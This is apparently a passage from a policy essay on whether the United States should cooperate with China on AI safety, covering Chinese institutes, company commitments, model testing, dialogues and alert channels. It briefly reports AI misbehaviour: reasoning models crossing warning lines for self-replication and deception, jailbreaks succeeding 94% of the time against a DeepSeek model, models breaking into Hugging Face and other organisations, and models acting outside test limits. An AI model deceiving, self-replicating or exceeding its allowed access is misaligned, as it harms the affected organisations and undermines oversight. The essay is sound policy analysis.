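Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 two of China's best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network. That same month, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and institutions in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute.

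The other institutes formed their network without China. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as an attempt to gain the seat China had been denied. Its experts include Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the two Chinese guests on the Sanders panel, and its main public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

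CnAISDA clearly followed foreign contact, but its design suggests that Beijing mainly wanted representation abroad. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and now has more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget for CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network with no secretariat. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

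Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions, and that some of the scientists involved sincerely worry about catastrophe. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A body that officials support for prestige could still give people like Yao more influence over policy, much as arms control talks strengthened specialists in the foreign ministry. But CnAISDA does not test models or regulate companies.

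### What Chinese companies promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. Each company was to specify which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. The only Chinese company to sign in Seoul was Zhipu, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University and is now called Z.AI. Two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris.

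After a Shanghai conference in July 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the three Chinese companies had kept the promise, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* named five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, all of them American-owned. Chinese companies have a worse record of producing these documents, but the institute, an American non-profit, said even these five frameworks did little to constrain the companies.

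Z.AI has since produced a framework, 21 months after the Paris deadline. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. They argue that developers of open-weight models should set stricter limits before release, because they cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. For lack of evidence, they do not list loss of human control among the risks that open release makes worse. The framework offers guidance to open-weight developers in general, so the useful test of its effect on Z.AI will be whether the company ever withholds a model's weights because of it.

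China also has a domestic version of the Seoul promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. According to AI Frontiers, these commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones, which is good evidence of foreign influence. The companies also had a domestic reason to sign, since the ministry helps regulate them. In July 2025, the alliance issued a new version with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks, which DeepSeek did not sign.

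DeepSeek's conduct does not suggest that its signature in 2024 made much difference. Five months after signing, the company released its R1-0528 model. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, cites American government tests in which common methods of getting round a model's safeguards got harmful answers from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for leading American models. The testers worked for a rival government, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But the gap was very large, and anyone can repeat the tests because the model is open-weight.

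Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai and found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already considered burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people argued that American chip controls made things worse by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but Chinese companies have an obvious interest in making this argument.

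### Shanghai AI Lab's tests

The most substantive change is in testing. Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed laboratory, reported tests of 18 models in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight were Chinese, nine were American and one was French. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems, but not politically sensitive content.

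In each area, the researchers asked where people might use the model, who might misuse it or what else might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They used the answers to define a "yellow line" and a "red line". The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable outcome. If a model crosses it, development, release or both should stop.

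| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception | Most models were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |
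| Collusion | Tested, but not graded |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers did warn that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

This work shows clear foreign influence. The researchers cite safety policies and research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ran some of the tests on Inspect, free software from the British institute. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results brought Chinese testing closer to American and British work in both subject and method. Britain helped improve Chinese safety testing by publishing Inspect, without negotiating an agreement.

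A Chinese laboratory would have its own reasons to test models for these dangers, since it wants influence over Chinese standards and an accident could start in China as easily as abroad. Still, the timing and the borrowed tools make foreign influence more likely here than in most of the other cases.

It is much less clear that the tests have changed what companies do. Shanghai AI Lab cannot order Alibaba or DeepSeek to withdraw a model, and because no model crossed a red line, nobody had to decide whether to stop work on one. The lab's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas. It adds ways to reduce the risks but leaves out collusion and biological and chemical weapons.

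Another state-backed tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has been less consistent. Its 2024 safety benchmark tested, among other things, whether models seek power, but its early 2025 update reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. In February 2026 the academy expanded the benchmark again to include extreme risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register for the tests, which does not mean they are required to pass them.

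### Where binding rules come from

China's newest binding AI rules mostly respond to problems at home. They include restrictions on AI companions and a requirement that universities, research institutes and companies set up ethics committees, both described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia AI's newsletter. Chinese authorities also issued several warnings about autonomous agents in 2026, after the agent OpenClaw became popular, and neither the rules nor the warnings required a foreign summit.

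Even wording that seems to come from abroad may have earlier Chinese sources. Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" appeared in ethical norms from China's science ministry in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit. In July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to safety, according to Xiao. A leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Concern about safety has therefore reached the top of the Party, but Graylin found that regulators were still mainly interested in political content.

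A new working group at TC260, the committee behind the filtering standard, could bring testing methods that Chinese researchers partly learned from abroad into Chinese standards. Its chairman is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for anticipating extreme risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But one of the vice-chairmen comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group could just as easily write more standards on political content.

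### What Track 2 participants say they achieved

Apart from Shanahan's claim about the nuclear statement, participants mostly claim that the talks improved understanding. The longest-running AI dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. It began in 2019 and has held 12 rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, first published in 2024, which could help negotiators define incidents for the alert channel.

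Scientists have gone further in a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on five things that AI systems should not do or help people do, including copying themselves without human approval and developing weapons. Chinese experts have also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments support. Bengio (2026) lists China among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated advisers for the latest edition.

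Former officials value unofficial Track 2 talks as a place to try out ideas. Sarah Beran, who oversaw China policy at Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, Americans in unofficial meetings suggested ways to resume them, and the two governments then negotiated through formal channels. Samm Sacks said that several AI meetings in China in the summer of 2026 were "very substantive", partly because nobody had to reach a public consensus.

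Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, and participants have an interest in believing their meetings matter. But they also admit to limits. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in talks on economics and AI, told NPR that such meetings can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot replace leadership. China Focus says the research rarely reaches policymakers in Washington, and there is no formal process for sending the glossary's definitions to America's standards agency. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

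### "AI safety in parallel"

The two governments might still learn from each other, even if they are unlikely to change each other's policies by agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act on AI risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Talks would help both do it better, and a binding agreement would be an additional benefit.

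American and Chinese specialists would exchange approaches to testing, such as how to check whether a model can help design a virus or evade its operator. Because some tests also reveal how to build the dangerous ability, the specialists would share only what improved safety much more than capability. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which the United States should probably want even an adversary to use. If technical details were too sensitive, the specialists could discuss general approaches.

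The talks would also give each side a better idea of how seriously the other takes a danger. Sheehan argues that people in a long technical discussion can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, though he does not expect Americans to trust Chinese assurances. Like other advocates of narrow talks, he would keep export controls out of them, and he says the Americans should leave if Beijing only wants a bargain over chips.

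Because this proposal involves no joint text, it avoids much of premise 3. It also sets a lower bar for premise 4. It would be enough for a Chinese laboratory to adopt a better test for biological weapons because it did not want to cause a disaster, even if Beijing did not accept American values or keep a burdensome promise. Shanghai AI Lab's use of British software suggests that this can happen.

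One difficulty is that AI talks might teach Chinese officials how to sound serious about safety, as Kinzelbach found that the EU's human rights talks taught them how to answer criticism. Bluffing specialists about how a test works would be harder than deflecting a diplomat's question about a prisoner, but Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. Another difficulty is that Sheehan also wants Americans to learn from Chinese regulation, particularly its systems for registering and testing models, though he rejects the parts that conflict with free speech. Someone who thinks that only Americans should shape American rules would still dislike this, even though American lawmakers could ignore any Chinese idea.

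### The critics whom foreigners do not meet

Foreign participants in these talks hear a narrow range of Chinese opinion because the state silences independent critics such as Lao Dongyan. Wang adds that censors have removed articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign systems, and that police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera at a 2023 Halloween parade in Shanghai.

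The Chinese experts foreigners meet usually have official connections. Xue Lan, for instance, advises the State Council. Tsinghua, where Xue and Fu Ying work, is a state university, and Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials. Foreign researchers therefore have to wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's, as China Focus acknowledges.

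This makes agreement in such meetings weaker evidence of change and promises harder to enforce. When an American company breaks a safety promise, campaigners and journalists can embarrass it, and some can sue. China has few independent groups that could do the same. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that the Party's idea of safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

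The state does, however, allow considerable criticism of technical safety. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI, which runs its own risk-monitoring project, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated (*AI Safety in China*). Americans could learn a lot from such groups about whether Chinese models could help a terrorist. The same groups would be a poor source on how the police use facial recognition, so American officials should also listen to exiled lawyers and researchers. AI dialogue does not prevent them from doing so.

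### How to tell change from display

Statements and conferences are cheap, especially in English. Better evidence would involve a cost to someone in China.

China's response to a gene-editing scandal shows how foreign criticism could help change its AI policy. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. After an international outcry, the authorities turned against him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China also outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, required central approval for research on human genes and set up a national ethics committee. Foreign criticism was only part of the cause, since the case had also embarrassed Beijing, and *America and China Can Make AI Safer* vouches for the new rules only "on paper".

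The closest equivalent for AI would be a Chinese regulator refusing to register a model because it could help people make biological weapons. A mandatory test for that ability would be a good start, particularly if it came from Zhou's working group. If a company delayed a profitable model after a bad test result and published the reason, that would also be strong evidence. The reason would matter because Chinese officials have separately considered keeping advanced models from foreigners to protect Chinese technology.

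Some of this is unusually easy to check with open-weight models, because researchers abroad can download each new version from DeepSeek or Alibaba and repeat the same tests without relying on what Chinese officials tell them. If the 94% failure rate fell sharply across several companies soon after Chinese developers adopted methods from abroad, that would be good evidence against premise 4. Researchers would need to test the models' dangerous knowledge as well as their refusals, because users can strip safeguards from open weights. These tests would not reveal whether a laboratory had hidden an accident or what it was doing with unreleased models.

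## What happens if Washington refuses

Premise 5 is that Beijing would have less influence if Washington refused to cooperate than if it cooperated. This is plausible for joint standards but weak for the forms of cooperation now under way. Ending the AI dialogue or the alert channel would probably change Beijing's influence very little. Staying out of international forums is a separate kind of refusal, though critics of cooperation often treat the two as one, and it could increase Beijing's influence.

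### The comparison as an inequality

The objection depends on a comparison between two futures. It holds only if

v × (Ic − Ir) > B

Ic is Beijing's influence over AI rules if the United States cooperates, and Ir is its influence if the United States refuses. v is the harm from each unit of that influence. B is everything else the United States gains from cooperating, such as earlier warning of accidents, minus other harms, such as leaked technology.

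Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose influence runs from 0 to 100 and each point does 2 units of harm (v = 2).

| Invented case | Ic | Ir | v × (Ic − Ir) | B | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert channel | 31 | 30 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Joint standard, if Beijing could not spread its own | 45 | 30 | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Joint standard, if Beijing could spread its own | 45 | 50 | −10 | 12 | No |

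The alert channel gives Beijing one extra point of influence. Refusing it would make sense only if each point did more than 10 units of harm, five times the assumed figure.

When Ir is higher than Ic, as in the bottom row, the objection supports engagement. By refusing, the United States would lose the 12 units of benefit and suffer another 10 units of harm from Beijing's extra influence. Someone who feared the Party's rules more would choose a higher v, which would strengthen the case for engagement. That person might still refuse if cooperation leaked enough technology to make B very negative, but because of the leaks rather than the Party's influence over AI rules.

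The two joint standards differ only in Ir. With these figures, the objection holds as long as Ir is below 39. Someone unsure whether Ir is 30 or 50 should refuse only if the chance of 50 is less than 45%.

Most critics of cooperation discuss Ic and v at length but say very little about Ir, the influence the party would have over AI rules if Washington refused to cooperate. For now, Ir looks fairly low, because governments writing AI laws have borrowed more from the EU than from China.

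### The vacuum argument

Wong and Fedasiuk make the case for a high Ir. They share the objection's fear of Chinese rules, but they want the United States to contest international forums. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments are still deciding what AI rules should contain, and whoever sets standards early can keep an advantage for its companies.
2. China is offering rules, along with the equipment and training to go with them, while Washington treats international bodies as an obstacle to innovation.
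3. Export controls may slow Chinese AI, but they do not affect who writes the rules in countries where China already sells it.
4. If the United States stays away, much of the world will have to choose between Chinese and European approaches, and neither suits American companies.

They add that China can benefit from its diplomacy even if it is mostly for show, because a government that offers developing countries a plan will look more helpful than one that offers nothing.

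In July 2026, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva, inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing AI models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Wong and Fedasiuk report that the academy's own safety benchmark has a "content safety" category that includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A small regulator with no tests of its own might borrow the whole benchmark, including the political questions. China and ASEAN have also agreed to launch an AI safety network.

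Wong and Fedasiuk recommend that Washington look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India, which are each developing their own approaches, rather than work only with like-minded governments. They think the hardest part will be getting Americans to agree on what they want other countries to do with AI. This weakens the recommendation, because a US delegation cannot contest much without an agreed position.

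The vacuum argument also assumes that a forum matters as much without the United States as with it. Beijing's influence through a forum depends on its share of the drafting and on how many countries follow the result. Suppose that with the United States present, China wrote 30% of a text that 60 countries followed. Multiplying the two gives an influence of 18. If the United States left, China might write 50%. Its influence would then rise to 25 if 50 countries followed the text, but fall to 15 if only 30 did.

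Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of making progress. A critic could take that as a reason to stay away from a forum where Beijing was likely to get its way. Refusal would work best against a body that could achieve little without the United States. It would be least effective against one like WAICO, because China can supply by itself the training and technology that WAICO's members want.

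### Talks with Beijing and contests in forums

Wong and Fedasiuk propose nothing on bilateral talks with Beijing. They mention the Chinese guests on the Sanders panel as part of China's diplomatic offensive, so they may well be wary of such talks. Someone could accept their whole argument and still oppose the AI dialogue, because Washington makes two separate choices:

| | Contests international forums | Mostly resists or avoids them |
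|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with Beijing** | Biden administration in 2024 | Trump administration since the AI talks of September 2026 |
| **Refuses to** | Possible, but neither administration's policy since 2024 | Trump administration for most of 2025 |

The Trump administration both refused and sought international cooperation on AI within a few days in September. Roytburg observes that Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN while his Treasury secretary was proposing a formal alert channel with China.

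The vacuum argument is about forums, so it gives little reason to expect Beijing's influence to rise if Washington ended the bilateral dialogue. Chinese diplomats might win some sympathy by blaming the Americans for walking out, but they would lose whatever standing the talks had given them. These effects are small and opposite, so Ic and Ir are about equal, and the decision on an alert channel depends almost entirely on B.

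Current American policy is odd if the only concern is the Party's influence over AI rules, because Washington resists the forums where a larger American role would be most likely to limit that influence.

### Rejecting global rules, and the UN panel

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared warnings about AI to those about climate change and said he would not stifle the technology's growth. EconoTimes reported that in Shenzhen two months later, he again opposed global regulation but acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

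Refusing to cooperate keeps Beijing from writing rules for Americans, since a state can decline to sign a treaty, but other countries can still agree on rules without the United States. Refusing also makes Beijing look better. Roytburg points out that Xi's talk of human control, contrasted with Trump's rejection of oversight, let China present itself as the responsible party.

Washington and Beijing sometimes take the same side on AI rules. Before the General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing supported them (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On that proposal, Trump was resisting European rules more than the Party's.

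The UN's scientific panel on AI is the best test so far of what happens when Washington objects. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up the panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and to hold an annual dialogue on AI governance. Speaking there for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq asked for a process based on sovereignty, equity and transparency (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

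The United States did not block the resolution, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. It called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to an expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, according to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer.

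The American objection did not stop the panel, but it does not seem to have given Beijing control of it either. After the vote, China's representative asked the experts to make capacity-building (help for poorer countries) a "core issue". The panel's first report, in July, covered capacity-building, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report had moved the UN beyond that subject into safety and security. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a prominent critic of authoritarian government. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

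By July, the United States was taking part again at a low level. A White House adviser spoke at the first session of the dialogue in Geneva, which all 193 member states could attend, and emphasised adoption and economic growth. Washington had isolated itself in February without gaining any control over the panel, but Beijing gained mostly in appearance. The case supports a weak version of the vacuum argument.

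### Democracies first, and the cybercrime convention

Democracies could also agree on rules among themselves and invite others later. The technology policy specialist Heather West defended this approach in a discussion published by CEPA, a research institute in Washington. West thought it made sense to start with a small group of aligned countries, because broad consensus is hard to reach when governments mean different things by AI safety.

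Knight (2025), a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, sets out a fuller programme in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*. Knight wants Washington to help shape its allies' regulations, put more staff and money into ISO, and keep leading the network of AI safety institutes. Knight would also subsidise research on open-source AI, because the best models will not spread if most countries cannot afford them.

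This approach would keep Beijing out of the drafting, but democracies disagree about what the rules should say. The EU has a binding AI law, though it has delayed part of it by 16 months, while Washington prefers voluntary arrangements. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their June 2026 summit without mentioning the group's own reporting framework for AI developers.

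Democracies have tried something similar on cybercrime. In 2001, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature. It defines crimes such as hacking and helps police share evidence across borders, and any country can ask to join. By 2025 it had 78 parties, but China, India and Russia had not joined, and many developing countries saw it as a European treaty, according to an article in Lawfare.

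Russia exploited that resentment in 2019 by proposing, with the support of 17 other countries, that the UN write a global cybercrime treaty. The United States first campaigned against the idea, then negotiated, and finally accepted it conditionally (The Fletcher Forum's *Cybercrime Negotiations*). Critics said that signing would make Washington complicit in a treaty with weak human rights protections. Supporters replied that the United States could not improve the text if it left the negotiations (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention*). The objection to AI cooperation with China raises almost the same dispute.

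The negotiators adopted a text by consensus in August 2024. Early in the talks, China had proposed making it a crime to spread false information online that could cause serious social disorder. The final treaty does not include this crime. It says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression, and it lets governments refuse to help with a prosecution that they believe is based on someone's political opinions. Iran tried unsuccessfully to delete some of these protections in the last days of the talks.

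The United States won those changes with help from European and Latin American governments, which wanted many of them too. But the United States failed to remove a serious danger. The treaty lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that severely. Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* calls the result a significant risk to human rights and security. A senior member of the American delegation has since defended the treaty in Lawfare. To critics who complain that it lets a state claim jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad against its citizens, he or she replies that states routinely do this already.

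Seventy-two countries signed the U.N. cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025 (Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*). The United States had helped to improve the treaty but did not sign it there. The complicity argument tends to overlook the option of helping to improve a treaty without signing it.

This is the best available evidence that Ir can be higher than Ic in a forum that will go ahead anyway. Without the Americans and their allies, Russia and China would have faced much less resistance to a broader list of crimes. The resulting treaty might also have attracted fewer countries. The Lawfare article, written before the ceremony, predicted that even the improved version would be much less effective without the United States. Starting with democracies still influenced the UN treaty, because its negotiators took many of their definitions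 from the Budapest Convention.

### Exporting American AI, and the letter to 35 countries

The Trump administration is trying to counter Chinese influence by selling American technology and building a coalition around it. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* contrasts the American approach, based on private companies and alliances among democracies, with Beijing's emphasis on sovereignty and multilateral forums. The main coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. After a summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a looser statement on AI opportunities.

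In mid-August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories that they could not also join competing initiatives. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from the draft. Countries that joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways". Tanner and colleagues count the United States among the 35, so the letter would go to 34 foreign governments.

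The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send it. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that it was still unsent on 19 August. There appears to have been no public report since then that any government has received it. But in mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that Washington was still signalling that a country might not be able to belong to both groups.

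Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It was the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, which wants its minerals, and it has a long border with China. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) describes growing pressure on the country to choose between the two groups.

WAICO's reported membership has not grown since the draft leaked. The threat may have deterred some governments, or those that wanted to join may already have done so. Either way, the letter would mostly affect which groups countries belong to. Kazakhstan's AI law, for example, resembles the EU's, and leaving WAICO would not make that law more like US law.

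A threat to exclude countries also works only if they value what they would lose. In July the State Department offered three Pax Silica grants of $1 million to $50 million each, at most $150 million in total, though more money will probably follow. Several participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues questioned what the coalition had to offer. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using the best American models, because Washington had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If access to American models looks unreliable, governments have more reason to keep a Chinese option open.

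American companies can add to the problem. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they used an open Chinese model instead, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council (Roytburg). Exporting American AI could reduce Beijing's influence more than any speech at the UN, but only if foreigners can rely on the product.

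### The Wolf Amendment

Space policy offers one example of a long refusal to cooperate bilaterally. In 2011, Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia who was worried about espionage and human rights, added a clause to a spending law. It barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. Congress has kept renewing the ban, though later versions exempt projects that NASA certifies carry no risk of leaking sensitive technology and involve no Chinese officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. The clause has also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is now influential in AI policy.

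The ban did not stop China's space programme. China completed its own space station in 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. It would probably have built the station even without the ban, because it had approved the project before the ban began in 2011. Nobody can say how much technology the ban kept from leaking.

The law did hinder American science. In 2013, NASA officials barred Chinese researchers from a conference on planets outside the solar system. NASA reversed the decision after Wolf pointed out that the law did not cover multilateral meetings. When China offered foreign scientists samples from an earlier Moon mission, NASA had to certify to Congress that its researchers could apply.

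The ban did not leave the rules for space to Beijing, though. In 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026. China and Russia's plan for a rival Moon base has attracted far fewer countries. Thailand and Senegal have joined both groups, and Washington did not make them choose.

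The United States refused to work with China in space for years and still spread its own norms, because it offered other countries a set of written norms and a part in an attractive programme. That counts against the idea that refusing bilateral talks must create a vacuum. It also weakens the case for a policy that refuses talks and offers no rules of its own. The comparison is imperfect, because few countries can reach the Moon without help from a major space power, whereas anyone can download a Chinese AI model.

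### How much cooperation is worth

If refusing talks makes little difference to Beijing's influence, the decision depends on how valuable cooperation would be. The argument that it would be very valuable starts with AI accidents that have already crossed borders. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and researchers have caught models from Google and China's Moonshot acting outside the limits of their tests (German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026)). An AI agent that copied itself to servers abroad could do damage before anyone there knew where it came from. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone".

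An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the largest AI systems. The UN panel estimates that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that governments usually begin with narrow, practical measures, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety, and add to them later.

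Critics can reply that B is small if Beijing does not keep its promises. The German Marshall Fund article favours talks but says that recent engagement between the two countries has produced little except frustration. China's delays in reporting COVID-19 are a more specific reason for doubt.

Dishonesty would greatly reduce the value of an alert channel but might not make it worthless. Suppose there were a 10% chance each year of a Chinese AI accident that harmed the United States, and that a prompt warning would prevent $20 billion of damage. The channel would be worth $2 billion a year if Beijing always gave the warning, and $200 million a year if it did so one time in ten, which is still far more than the cost of staffing it. These numbers are invented too, and a critic could reasonably choose lower ones.

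Part of the channel's benefit does not depend on Chinese honesty, because American officials could also use it to warn Beijing about an escaped American model. Chinese officials might not believe the warning, but they would be more likely to believe it if it came through an established channel than in a first phone call during a crisis.

Low trust weakens the case for joint standards much more. Most of their benefit would come from years of compliance inside laboratories that foreigners cannot inspect, while Beijing would gain its influence over the wording as soon as the two governments published the text. If China then ignored the technical requirements, B would be close to zero, and even a small increase in Beijing's influence would make the objection hold.

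An alert channel could also make B negative if American agencies treated Beijing's silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong. To avoid this, they would need to watch for Chinese accidents as closely as they would without the channel.
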